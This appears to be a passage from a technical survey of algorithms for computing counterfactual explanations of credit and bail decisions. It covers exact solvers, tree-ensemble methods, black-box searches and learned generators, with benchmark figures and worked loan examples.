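Karimi and colleagues call MACE model-agnostic because the same method works for trees, forests, linear models and neural networks. Elsewhere, the term often means that a method only needs to query a model, without seeing how it works (black-box access). MACE does not meet that definition because it needs every branch and weight to write the formula.

A lender can therefore run MACE on its own model, but probably not on a credit score that it buys from another company. A refused applicant or a journalist can't run it without the lender's help. The certificate also depends on this access, because queries reveal the model's decisions only on the records tested. They can't rule out a nearer counterfactual unless someone tests every possible record, which is feasible for the Public Safety Assessment because it uses only nine facts.

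### From a general solver to mixed-integer programming

MACE is practical for simple models but very slow for neural networks. These are its average times in seconds per person for the sum of changes, at an accuracy of 10⁻⁵:

| Model | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7 | 25 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Random forest | 85 | 90 | 20 |
| Neural network | 44,470 | 4,736 | 257 |

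The network had only two layers of ten ReLU units, yet explaining one prediction on Adult took more than 12 hours on average. The paper's text gives an upper limit of three hours, which its table contradicts. Finding the nearest person in the data took less than eight seconds in every setting.

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, made the search much faster by writing the network as a mixed-integer program. They give each unit a yes/no variable a, which is 1 when the unit is active. If z always lies between L and U, the rules for its output h are:

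- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ U · a
- h ≤ z − L · (1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

These rules force h to equal z when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. If the number of loans can range from 0 to 10, L is −2 and U is 8 for the unit that counts loans beyond the second.

Tighter bounds can remove cases. Within a distance of 0.1, our applicant has between two and four loans, so z is between 0 and 2. Because z is never negative, the solver can replace h with z. Many units have only one possible case near the person's actual record, so Mohammadi and colleagues start with a very small distance and double it until a counterfactual appears, then use binary search within the last interval.

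The bounds must also account for how units depend on each other. Suppose, ignoring the ReLU step, that one unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes −x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 2. Bounding each unit separately only shows that their sum is between −6 and 6, although it is always 0. Mohammadi and colleagues get tighter bounds by replacing each ReLU with a few linear inequalities and solving for the smallest and largest value of every unit, layer by layer.

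On a network of the same size as MACE's, their programs found counterfactuals at similar distances in far less time, and MACE failed to finish for some people. They were also faster than DiCE, the gradient method from the previous section, and found nearer counterfactuals. But their running time grew faster than DiCE's as networks got larger, and the solver became numerically unstable. On COMPAS, coverage averaged over networks of increasing depth was 99.1% for one version and 93.7% for another, compared with 96.4% for DiCE. Full coverage is guaranteed mathematically, but rounding in the software can prevent it.

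### What these methods owe to neural-network verification

Most of these techniques come from neural-network verification, which tries to prove properties of a network, such as that small changes to an image never alter its classification. Verifiers and MACE both check whether any input within a given distance gets a different output. A result of "unsatisfiable" is what people verifying a network hope for, because it rules out an adversarial example within that distance, but it also means that no change that small would help a refused applicant.

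MACE's method of turning programs into formulas comes from software verification. Mohammadi and colleagues took their rules for ReLU units, their linear approximation and part of their code from earlier work on verifying neural networks. Their task is harder because a verifier can stop at a small fixed distance, but a counterfactual search has to keep widening until it finds a counterfactual, and the bounds loosen as it widens.

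Verifiers now handle much larger networks, but they don't always reach an answer. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) used image classifiers with up to 230,000 ReLU units. They limited the verifier to 60 seconds per query on the larger networks and added a third possible answer, "unknown". On the largest network, tested with three images of handwritten digits, the verifier took over an hour per image. It found counterfactuals for an average of 207 pixels per image and left an average of 249 unresolved. A lender that sets a time limit would also need to allow for "unknown" as an answer.

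### How hard the problem is

Better software can't remove the difficulty entirely, because the problem itself is hard for some types of model. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected the proven results for each type in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Finding a nearest counterfactual is easy for a linear model or a single decision tree. In our applicant's tree, we can find the nearest record that satisfies each of the two approving clauses, at distances of 0.15 and 0.2, and pick the nearer one. For ReLU networks and ensembles of trees, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem becomes hard even for a linear model if a neural network judges which records are plausible.

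Artelt and colleagues also prove that approximate answers can be just as hard to find. They use Wachter and colleagues' objective with yes/no features. For neural networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees and nearest-neighbour models, they show that no fast method can guarantee an objective value within any fixed factor of the best one. Even a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model doesn't help. (All this assumes that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.)

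The proof for trees starts from 3-SAT, an NP-hard puzzle in which the task is to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition is about three yes/no variables, such as "x₁ is no, or x₂ is yes, or x₃ is no". Artelt and colleagues build one small tree per condition, which outputs 0 if the condition holds and a huge number if it fails. The average of the trees is 0 only if every condition holds. They then ask for a counterfactual with a score of 0. A single failed condition makes the objective too large to count as an approximate answer, so any method that guarantees an approximate answer would also solve the puzzle.

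In this construction, it is hard to reach the target score at all. Lenders rarely have that problem, because their data include people whom the model approves, and each of those records is a valid counterfactual. But the nearest such record may be far away or impossible for the applicant to reach, so finding a good counterfactual is still hard. The theorems also concern the worst case and don't cover continuous features such as income, as Artelt and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest looking for reasonable counterfactuals instead of the nearest one, and choosing a different type of model where exact explanations matter. A lender whose linear model or single tree is about as accurate as its neural network therefore has good reason to use the simpler model.

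For lenders that do use larger networks, *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested how close a fast heuristic comes to the exact answer. The heuristic tries changes to single features as well as steps along the network's gradient, and tests only records that satisfy the rules. The experiments used HELOC, Adult, COMPAS and another credit dataset, with networks of 2 to 32 layers of 64 units each. The heuristic took a median of 0.061 seconds. In the 3,448 cases where an exact solver proved the nearest distance within its time limit, the heuristic came within 1% of that distance 82.7% of the time. The solver is more likely to finish on easy cases, so the heuristic may do worse on the rest, where the true nearest distance is unknown.

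## Counterfactuals for forests of decision trees

Lenders often use tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. In a random forest, the trees vote or average their predictions. In boosted trees, each tree contributes a score and is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. MACE can explain a random forest, but it took an average of 90 seconds per person on the Credit data. Methods built for trees can be much faster because they use the way trees divide the possible records.

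### Constant inside a box, with a jump at the edge

Suppose our invented lender uses two trees with one split each. The income tree gives 1 point to anyone who earns at least 45,000, and the job tree gives 1 point to anyone with a salaried job. The lender approves at 1 point. Our applicant earns 30,000 and works for herself, so she has no points and the lender refuses her. The two splits divide all possible records into four boxes:

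| Income | Job | Points | Distance from our applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45,000 | Not salaried | 0 | 0 |
| At least 45,000 | Not salaried | 1 | 0.15 |
| Below 45,000 | Salaried | 1 | 1 |
| At least 45,000 | Salaried | 2 | 1.15 |

The distance is the sum of changes from the first section, with an income range of 100,000. For each feature, the distance to a box is zero if the applicant's value is within the box's limits, and otherwise the gap to the nearest edge. The nearest approved box starts at an income of 45,000, so her nearest counterfactual has that income.

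A gradient search can't find this counterfactual. A raise of 1,000 leaves her in the same box with the same score, so the gradient is zero and the search would never leave her current record. At 45,000 the score jumps, so the gradient is undefined there.

The nearest approved box is easy to find among four, but real ensembles have far more. If the trees together use 20 thresholds on each of ten features, they divide the possible records into 21¹⁰ boxes, or about 17 trillion.

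### Fixing one tree at a time

Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017) presented Feature Tweaking in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*. For each tree that votes against the person, the method lists the paths that end in a favourable vote. For each path, it changes the person's record to meet the path's conditions by a small margin. It then runs the whole forest on every changed record and, among those the forest approves, returns the one that differs least from the original.

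This works for our applicant, but suppose the lender now requires 2 points. Feature Tweaking builds one record with a higher income and another with a salaried job. Each record satisfies only one tree, so the lender refuses both. The method returns nothing, although the lender would approve her with both changes. It never tries them together because no single tree contains both conditions.

A change that gains a point from one tree can lose a point from another. Suppose a third tree gives 1 point to everyone except salaried people who earn less than 35,000. Our applicant already has that point. Taking a salaried job would gain her the job tree's point but lose her this one.

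Tolomei and colleagues tested the method on adverts from a Yahoo network. Their forest had 1,000 trees and 45 features, and it predicted whether visitors would stay on the advertiser's page for longer than about a minute. The method found a recommendation for 58.5% of the low-quality adverts with a margin of 0.01 standard deviations, 77.4% with a margin of 0.5, and 63.2% with a margin of 1. This is probably because trees in a forest often split the same feature at slightly different values, so a wider margin satisfies several trees at once until it crosses a threshold in others.

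The rule for building records has two other weaknesses. As printed, it moves every feature on the path to just past its threshold, even one that already meets the condition. Someone who earns 60,000 on a path that requires more than 45,000 would get a counterfactual income just above 45,000. The rule also sets a yes/no entry with a threshold of 0.5 to slightly above 0.5 instead of to 1, which may be why none of the method's answers were plausible in the tests of MACE. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) uses a version of Feature Tweaking that instead computes the smallest change into each favourable box. The paper uses Feature Tweaking because the method is fast and can handle extra constraints, such as plausibility.

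Neither repair makes the method account for several trees together. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) ran it on forests of 100 trees and found that it failed for 41% of people on COMPAS and 63% on home-equity credit data. On breast-cancer data, the failure rate rose from 69% with five trees to 93% with 100.

### One integer program, written for attackers and for applicants

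An integer program can handle all the trees at once. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) wrote one in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* to find the smallest change to an input that makes a tree ensemble misclassify it. They were motivated by security software, such as a filter that a spammer wants to get past.

The program has a yes/no variable for each threshold and a variable for each leaf. For the lender that requires 2 points, let p be 1 if income is below 45,000, and let s be 1 if the job is not salaried. Let a₀ and a₁ stand for the income tree's leaves worth 0 and 1 points, and b₀ and b₁ for the job tree's. The program minimises 0.15 · (1 − p) + (1 − s) under these rules:

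- a₀ + a₁ = 1 and b₀ + b₁ = 1, so the record reaches one leaf in each tree
- a₀ = p and b₀ = s, so the leaves match the record
- a₁ + b₁ ≥ 2, so the lender approves

The only solution has p = 0 and s = 0, at a distance of 1.15, and is the counterfactual that Feature Tweaking did not find. The program can express the distance through the thresholds alone because the nearest record in a box lies on the box's edge for each feature whose limit the applicant does not already meet.

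Real ensembles need two more kinds of rule. The first relates thresholds on the same feature. If another tree splits income at 60,000 and p′ is 1 below that threshold, then p ≤ p′, since anyone below 45,000 is also below 60,000. The second applies to one-hot categories. If a category has three entries, exactly two must be 0. This second rule keeps both an attacker's input and an applicant's counterfactual valid.

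Researchers on explanations reached the same idea independently, it seems. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, trace it to an integer program that Cui and colleagues also published in 2015, and they don't cite the work on evasion. Kantchelian and colleagues, for their part, knew of only one earlier paper on evading tree ensembles, which used a genetic algorithm. The solver finds the same record whether an attacker or an applicant wants it. (A later section compares the two purposes.)

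Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to measure how easily models confuse handwritten 2s and 6s. They took 100 images that seven models all classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to fool by all four distance measures, although they were among the most accurate models. For the neural network and one other model, the researchers had only heuristic searches, which can miss the smallest change, so those two models may be easier to fool than they appeared.

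They also retrained the boosted trees on altered images, each with at most 28 changed pixels. An attacker then had to change more pixels to fool the model, but smaller changes than before were enough under the other three distances. Similarly, a lender that makes its model stable under one distance could make it less stable under another.

### A program with fewer yes/no variables

Integer programs take longer to solve as the number of yes/no variables grows. Earlier programs for explaining forests needed one for each leaf and one for each level of a continuous feature. A tree of depth five has up to 32 leaves, so 100 trees need up to 3,200 variables for the leaves alone. Parmentier and Vidal's program, OCEAN, needs at most 500 to describe the paths through the same forest.

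Fewer yes/no variables are needed because a record follows only one path through a tree. It goes left or right at each level, so five yes/no variables are enough to describe its path to any of the 32 leaves. Continuous variables then trace the path. A quantity of 1 enters at the top of the tree, and each split passes on everything it receives. The quantity can go left only if the variable for that level is 1, and right only if it is 0.

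The paths through different trees must also describe the same person. The income tree can't send our applicant right at 45,000 while another tree sends her left at 40,000. For each numeric feature, OCEAN divides the range at every threshold in the forest and adds a continuous variable for how full each interval is. An interval can begin to fill only when the one below it is full:

- If a tree sends the record right at 45,000, the interval below 45,000 must be full, and the interval above must contain at least a small amount.
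- If a tree sends the record left at 45,000, the interval above must be empty.

With thresholds at 40,000 and 45,000, an income of 42,000 fills the lowest interval, two-fifths of the next and none of the last.

Each category has its own variable, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. A split on "salaried or not" sends the record right only if the variable for "salaried" is 1. Parmentier and Vidal prove that the path variables force the category variables to take whole values, even if the program treats them as continuous. The counterfactual therefore needs no rounding, and the categories add no yes/no variables that would make the program harder to solve.

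Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with other methods on forests of 100 trees with up to five levels, using 20 people per dataset. The older integer program in the table is their own version of the method by Cui and colleagues. Times are average seconds per person. The figure in brackets shows how many times farther from the person Feature Tweaking's counterfactuals were than the nearest ones.

| Dataset | Features | Feature Tweaking | MACE | Older integer program | OCEAN |
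|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11 | 3.0 (15.9) | 20.6 | 28.4 | 1.2 |
| Credit | 14 | 29.4 (10.2) | 41.3 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 22.7 (4.5) | 15.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| German Credit | 9 | 16.3 (4.8) | 19.0 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Online news | 47 | 10.1 (31.7) | Over 900 | Over 900 | 3.0 |
| Spam | 57 | No answer | Over 900 | Over 900 | 2.7 |

OCEAN, the exact method, was faster than the heuristic on every dataset, so there was no trade-off between speed and quality here. The older program was slightly faster than OCEAN only on COMPAS, which has few features. MACE's counterfactuals were up to 20% farther from the original point than the optimal ones, probably because it ran with an accuracy of only 10⁻³. Even with 500 trees, OCEAN finished within two minutes on the hardest dataset, while MACE and the older program ran for more than five hours without finishing.

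The figures for Feature Tweaking's distance are less certain than the rest. On COMPAS, Khouna and colleagues found that its valid counterfactuals were about as near as possible, whereas the earlier paper found them 4.5 times as far away. The two papers used different implementations and prepared the data differently. The newer figure also excludes the 41% of people for whom the method failed, who may be the harder cases.

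### Keeping away from empty boxes

A forest assigns a decision to every box, including boxes that contain no training records. Parmentier and Vidal point out that its decisions there are fairly arbitrary, and a search for the nearest counterfactual tends to find such boxes. They exclude these boxes with an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random until each record is alone in a leaf. Unusual records end up alone after a few splits, so a short average path indicates an outlier.

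An isolation forest also consists of trees, so OCEAN can include it in the same program. Parmentier and Vidal train the forest on people in the favourable class and require the counterfactual's average path to have a minimum length. They choose this minimum so that 10% of the training records would count as outliers.

| Dataset | Plausible without the rule | Average cost without the rule | Average cost with the rule |
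|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 55% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Credit | 0% | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| COMPAS | 25% | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| German Credit | 25% | 0.09 | 1.13 |

With the rule, every counterfactual was plausible, as expected, since the same isolation forest seems both to impose the rule and to test plausibility. The costs are more informative. On Credit, all the low-cost counterfactuals were in sparsely populated regions, and a counterfactual that resembled real people with a favourable prediction had almost 19 times the cost. With the rule, solving took between 1.6 and 2.9 times as long on these datasets, but still less than two seconds.

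An isolation forest measures how rare a record is, not whether its fields are consistent with each other, so a lender would still need explicit rules to prevent contradictions like the one in Russell's HELOC explanations. OCEAN accepts such rules as further constraints. It can also penalize raising a feature more than lowering it.

### Working out the boxes in advance

OCEAN solves a new problem for every applicant, even though the forest and its boxes stay the same. Khouna and colleagues do most of the computation once, after the lender trains the model. They convert the forest into a single list of non-overlapping boxes that gives the same decision as the forest for every possible record. Their method merges boxes to avoid listing every combination of thresholds, but it doesn't guarantee the shortest list.

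They then sort the approved boxes into nested groups and store the smallest box that encloses each group. To explain a refusal, the search measures the distance from the applicant to each enclosing box. If the enclosing box is farther away than the nearest approved box found so far, nothing in the group can be nearer, so the search skips the group. The result is still exact even though the search examines few of the boxes. On diabetes data, each query visited about 700 of the 4.5 million entries in the index.

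Khouna and colleagues call the result a counterfactual map, and they tested it on forests of 100 trees with up to five levels. The table gives times in seconds. Vidal is an author of both methods, so the comparison is probably fair to OCEAN, the older one.

| Dataset | Preparing the map | 1,000 counterfactuals from the map | 1,000 counterfactuals from OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.2 | 1.4 | 619 |
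| Home-equity credit | 0.9 | 17.6 | 1,273 |
| Breast cancer | 557 | 45 | 1,143 |
| Diabetes | 468 | 32 | 42,983 |
| Seeds | 120 | 8.5 | 5,069 |

Preparing the map becomes worthwhile after about 11 explanations on the diabetes data and about 500 on the breast-cancer data. A large lender would reach either number quickly, but it would have to rebuild the map each time it retrained the model.

The quick preparation for bail and credit data is probably misleading. The tested versions of both datasets contain only yes/no and categorical features, which produce few boxes. The index for COMPAS had 280 entries and the one for home-equity credit about 4,800. The diabetes data have only eight features, but all are numeric, and the index took up 3.2 gigabytes. A lender whose forest uses exact incomes and balances should expect a result closer to that, or worse with more features. Khouna and colleagues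 acknowledge that extracting the boxes is the main obstacle to using maps on large problems.

They also tested LIRE, a heuristic that considers only boxes containing at least one person from the training data. It always returned a valid counterfactual and was about as fast as the map, but its counterfactuals were 1.1 to 3.4 times as far away as the nearest ones. Khouna and colleagues treat the extra distance as a shortcoming. Some of it may be worthwhile, though, because a box that contains a real person is more likely to describe a plausible record. The experiment did not measure plausibility.

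Exact methods can also return different counterfactuals. For one biopsy in the breast-cancer data, OCEAN and the map both found a counterfactual at a distance of 8, but OCEAN's changed a feature that the map's did not. Several counterfactuals were equally near, and each method returned one of them. Khouna and colleagues note that a map could easily list them all, which would give applicants several options, as Wachter and colleagues recommend.

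### A region instead of a single record

A nearest counterfactual lies on the edge of a box, so a small change in another feature might cause the applicant to be refused again. The regions described in the previous section avoid this, because the new decision holds for every record in them. Ignatiev and colleagues compute these regions for boosted trees in two stages.

The first stage finds the features to change. The program holds each feature in turn at its current value and checks whether changing the others could still reverse the decision. If so, that feature stays fixed. The second stage starts from the changed record and releases the unchanged features one at a time, as long as a solver can prove that the new decision holds for every value they might take.

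For the lender that requires only 1 point, suppose the program begins with income. Our applicant could still get approved by taking a salaried job, so the program keeps her income fixed and changes her job. In the second stage, the program finds that a salaried applicant gets approved at any income. The resulting explanation is "take a salaried job, whatever you earn".

If the program had begun with her job, its explanation would have been a higher income. Both explanations are minimal, meaning that no part of either is unnecessary, but the raise is at a distance of 0.15 and the job change at 1. The method doesn't use distance, so a lender that wants the nearest or easiest change would have to choose the order of the features carefully or compute several explanations.

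Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees for 21 public datasets, with 50 trees per class. It explained all 3,755 predictions, in 2.1 seconds on average. They also tried to list every counterfactual with the smallest possible number of changes, but the search hit a five-minute limit in 428 cases. When it finished, the list had a median of 19 entries and a maximum of 17,697, so even a complete list would often be useless to an applicant.

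They then compared the regions with single records from three other methods: DiCE, the method of Wachter and colleagues, and Growing Spheres, which samples records at increasing distances from the original.

| Method | Average number of changed features | Regions needed no more changes |
|---|---|---|
| Certified region | 2.0 | – |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 87% of cases |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 95% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 20.6 | 100% |

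Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison in the last row is unfair, because that method minimises the size of the changes rather than their number. The comparison with DiCE is closer, and DiCE was faster, averaging half a second. But when they computed a region around each of DiCE's records, the region left out at least one of the changed features in 22.6% of cases. Such a feature could have kept its original value without affecting the decision, so DiCE's change to it was unnecessary.

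On average, the certified regions left 58% of the features free to take any value. None of the 21 datasets concerned credit or bail, and the experiment treated every column as numeric, so the results don't show how well the method handles categories such as job type. The explanations may also be long, because a typical region requires changing one or two features and keeping about eight others as they are. An applicant who hears only about the changes loses the guarantee.

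## Searching with nothing but the model's answers

The exact methods in the last two sections need the model's weights or trees, so an auditor from outside the lender usually can't run them. Suppose the auditor can only submit records and read the answers, which may be scores or just "approved" and "refused". (Attackers often have the same limited access, as a later section describes.)

If the model uses ten categorical features with five values each, there are 5¹⁰ possible records, or about 9.8 million. At 100 queries a second, testing them all would take 27 hours. But applicants want short explanations, so the auditor can start with records that differ from the applicant's in at most three features:

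| Features changed | Choices of features | New values for each choice | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 45 | 16 | 720 |
| 3 | 120 | 64 | 7,680 |

That makes 8,441 records, which take less than a minute and a half to check. If the model rejects all of them, the auditor has proved that the applicant must change at least four features. The saving grows with the number of features. With 20 features, there are about 95 trillion possible records, but only 76,081 are within three changes of the applicant's.

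Numeric features make this much harder. If three features each have 100 possible values, there are 970,299 ways to change all three. The auditor then needs a way to choose which values to try.

### Copying an approved applicant

NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, takes the feature values in its counterfactuals from real people. It needs the model's scores and a set of past applicants with known outcomes. Brughmans and colleagues use the model's training data for this set. An outside auditor may not have that data, but similar records from elsewhere would probably work.

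NICE first finds the nearest past applicant whom the model approves and who did repay. Suppose that for the applicant in our loan example, this neighbour earns 45,000, has two open loans, is also self-employed and has never defaulted. NICE then copies the neighbour's values into the applicant's record one at a time:

| Record tested | Income | Open loans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant | 30,000 | 3 | −2 |
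| Copy income | 45,000 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Copy loans | 30,000 | 2 | −1 |
| Copy both | 45,000 | 2 | 0.5 |

NICE searches like Fernández-Loría and colleagues' method, but uses the neighbour's values instead of averages. Copying the neighbour's income raises the score most, so NICE keeps that change. It then copies the loan count as well, and the lender approves.

NICE always returns an answer because, at worst, it copies every value and ends with the neighbour's record, which the model approves. With ten differing features, the search takes at most 55 queries (10 + 9 + … + 1), once the auditor knows which past applicants the model approves.

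NICE's answer may not be the nearest counterfactual. Our applicant would need an income of only 40,000 with two loans, but NICE can't return this because the neighbour's record doesn't contain the value 40,000. An auditor could fix this with a binary search between 30,000 and 45,000. Four more queries would bring the income within 1,000 of the minimum.

Using a single neighbour also means that NICE can miss a closer counterfactual. Suppose another approved applicant earns 45,000 and has one loan. This person is farther away, at a distance of 0.35 instead of 0.25, so NICE never tries copying their loan count, even though that change alone would get our applicant approved at a distance of 0.2.

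NICE also creates a privacy problem in this example, because it has shown the applicant another customer's record. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) raises the same privacy objection to nearest-neighbour methods in general.

The example used the version of NICE that aims for few changes. The simplest version returns the neighbour itself, and another aims for the largest rise in score per unit of distance. A fourth also accounts for plausibility, using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on real records rebuilds unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests an implausible record.

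Brughmans and colleagues tested all four methods on 40 datasets, including Adult and German Credit, with 200 people from each. For random forests, NICE found a counterfactual for everyone, the search of Fernández-Loría and colleagues found one for 72%, and DiCE for 63%. The Fernández-Loría search can fail when the model predicts refusal for a record made up entirely of averages. GeCo, a genetic method, found one for 39% according to the paper's table and 35.5% according to its text.

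For neural networks, the version of NICE that aims for few changes took 15 milliseconds per person, compared with 131 seconds for DiCE. DiCE would have been faster with the networks' gradients, but Brughmans and colleagues gave every method the same black-box access.

They also ranked ten methods for each person, with 1 as the best. For random forests, the version of NICE that aims for few changes had an average rank of 1.3 for the number of changes, compared with 4.7 for the unaltered neighbour, but 4.1 for plausibility, compared with 2.9. A record that combines two real people is less likely to resemble anyone. The ranks somewhat overstate NICE's performance, because a method that found nothing for a person was ranked last on every measure.

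### Evolving a set of candidates

NICE requires the user to choose between few changes and plausibility before the search. MOC, which Dandl and three co-authors introduced in 2020, leaves that choice until afterwards. As Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, describe it, MOC measures four things separately for each candidate record:

- how far the model's output is from the wanted range;
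- the average change per feature, on the 0-to-1 scale from the first section;
- the number of changed features;
- the distance to the nearest real records.

One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. MOC returns every candidate that no other candidate dominates.

MOC uses an evolutionary search. It starts with a population of random variations on the applicant's record, then combines pairs of records and mutates the results. A mutation changes a number by a small random amount but replaces a category with another allowed one, so candidates never have values between categories. MOC also resets some features to the applicant's own values to limit the number of changes. It favours candidates that few others dominate and that differ from the rest, and repeats the process for many generations. Users can fix features or limit their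 ranges. They can also have mutations draw values that are typical given the rest of the record.

The returned set can include records that the model rejects. For example, closing one loan doesn't get our applicant approved, but the resulting record is nearer to hers than any valid counterfactual, so none of them dominates it. MOC can penalise such records during the search, but users still have to filter the results.

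In a demonstration on German Credit, a 22-year-old woman wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months. The model predicted a 41% chance that she was a good risk. MOC returned 136 records, of which 82 reached the required 50%. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% of them also reduced the amount. This tells her more than a single answer would, because it suggests that the length of the loan affects the model's prediction most. The model was only 64% accurate, though, so the advice may have little to do with her real chance of repaying.

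Like Wachter and colleagues, Dandl and colleagues prefer a set of explanations to a single one, although few applicants would read 82. Their software also extends NICE to return several counterfactuals.

*CountARFactuals* (2024) adds a tree-based model of the data to MOC, which is meant to speed up the search and make its results more plausible. The paper argues that neural networks that generate data are better suited to images than to tables.

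### Training a generator once

NICE and MOC start a new search for every applicant. A learned generator does most of its computation during training and can then produce a counterfactual for a new applicant almost immediately.

Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, train a generator by trial and error:

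1. An autoencoder compresses the applicant's record into a short list of numbers.
2. A network called the actor changes this list, and the autoencoder rebuilds a full record from it. For each categorical feature, the method picks the most probable value that the rules allow.
3. The lender's model classifies the new record. The reward is 1 for the wanted decision and 0 otherwise.
4. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward.

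The actor can follow the critic's gradient even if the lender's model is a random forest, which has no gradient of its own. The method therefore needs only the model's decisions, not its scores. Training also penalises large changes. It includes randomly chosen restrictions, such as "age may rise by at most five years", so users can set different restrictions for each applicant without retraining the generator.

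The table shows results on Adult, averaged over five types of model. The last two columns cover only valid counterfactuals, and lower numbers mean smaller changes. LORE fits simple rules to the model's decisions near the applicant and derives a counterfactual from them.

| Method | Valid | Change in categories | Change in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned generator | 98.6% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Nearest training record | 91.0% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
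| DiCE, random sampling | 99.9% | 0.05 | 1.76 |
| DiCE, genetic search | 33.9% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| LORE | 18.1% | 0.09 | 0.11 |

LORE and the genetic version of DiCE seem to find counterfactuals with small numeric changes, but they may have succeeded only with people who needed small changes. Samoilescu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Comparing the methods only on people for whom all of them succeeded would not solve it, because those are likely to be the easy cases.

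The test held sex, race, marital status and relationship fixed and allowed age only to increase. Using the nearest training record as the counterfactual failed for 9% of people because no record in the data met these rules and had the desired prediction. If a lender imposed such rules, NICE would no longer be guaranteed to find an answer, for the same reason.

On data from a Portuguese bank, which also mix numbers and categories, 98.3% of the generator's answers were valid. In the paper's own figures, the generator's changes to the bank's categorical features were no smaller than those given by the nearest training record (0.23 against 0.22), although the paper claims that the generator made smaller changes on every dataset.

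Training a generator takes a great many queries. Samoilescu and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 steps on one image dataset and 300,000 on another. A lender can easily query its own model that often, but an outside auditor with a limit on queries probably can't. The lender would also have to train a new generator, or at least check the old one, whenever it changed its model.

### Editing one feature at a time

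*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to edit the record without compressing it. The network picks a feature, picks a new value for it, and repeats these steps until it selects a stop action. Before each choice, the program sets the probability of forbidden edits to zero: any change to a fixed feature, any decrease in a feature that can only rise, and any second edit to the same feature.

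The reward multiplies four terms for validity, distance, plausibility and the number of changes. Users can weight each term or switch it off. Training aims to make the network produce each counterfactual with a probability proportional to its reward, so answers with lower rewards still appear sometimes. For our applicant, closing two loans is the same distance away as closing one and earning 10,000 more. If the plausibility term is off and the others have full weight, the first option should appear about 2.7 times as often because it changes one feature instead of two.

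CounterFlowNet treats numbers like categories by dividing each numeric range into bins and using the middle of the chosen bin. If our applicant changed only her income, she would need 50,000. With 64 equal bins between 0 and 100,000, the lowest sufficient income the method could suggest would be 50,781. With four bins, it would be 62,500.

On German Credit, with numeric features cut into four levels for every method, 99.5% of CounterFlowNet's answers were valid and all of them obeyed the rules. The random version of DiCE always gave valid answers and changed fewer features, but its answers were much less varied and 9% broke a rule. CounterFlowNet can also apply new rules after training. Under the strictest rules tested on Adult, 97% of its answers were valid without retraining and 99% with it. Each of these rules concerned a single feature, so the tests don't show whether the method avoids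 contradictions between features.

With 64 bins, CounterFlowNet made smaller numeric changes on all five datasets than the three methods it was compared with, but 6% of its answers on Lending Club were invalid, while the other methods had none. It also changed more categorical features than DiCE: 27% versus 5% on Adult, and 63% versus 4% on another credit dataset. The paper calls DiCE's advantage slight, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. An applicant who can easily earn a little more but can't change jobs might well prefer DiCE's answers.

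Categorical features cause trouble for other generators too. Jiang and colleagues built LAPACE, which compresses the applicant's record and moves it in steps towards a typical approved record. To test how well its generator imitates real data, they trained classifiers on generated and real records and compared their accuracy. Training on generated records lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points on HELOC and wine-quality data, which they treat as purely numeric, but by about 13 points on Adult, which has categorical features. This may be because LAPACE rounds each one-hot entry separately, so a generated record can have two jobs or none.

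LAPACE produced the most plausible counterfactuals in tests that included COMPAS, but returning the nearest training record was faster and among the best methods for distance. A new learned generator should have to beat that baseline.

### Why the rankings disagree

Most of these papers test their own method against a few others, each with its own data preparation. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz et al., 2026) provides a common benchmark with 14 methods and 18 datasets. The 14 don't include NICE, MOC or the three generators above, so the benchmark compares families of methods rather than the specific ones an auditor might choose. Its classification results come from logistic regressions and neural networks, so they don't show how the methods perform on forests.

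Most of the methods that explain individual predictions were valid nearly all the time. They differed more in other respects:

| Method | How it searches | Strong on | Weak on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADEX | Constrained gradient steps | Distance | Validity on mixed data |
| DiCE | Optimises a varied set | Few changes | Plausibility |
| CEGP | Moves towards a typical case | Few changes | Time (474 seconds on average) |
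| SACE | Adapts real cases | Plausibility | Distance |
| CCHVAE | Searches compressed records | Validity, plausibility, time (12 seconds) | – |
| PPCEF | Moves towards common kinds of record | Validity, plausibility | – |

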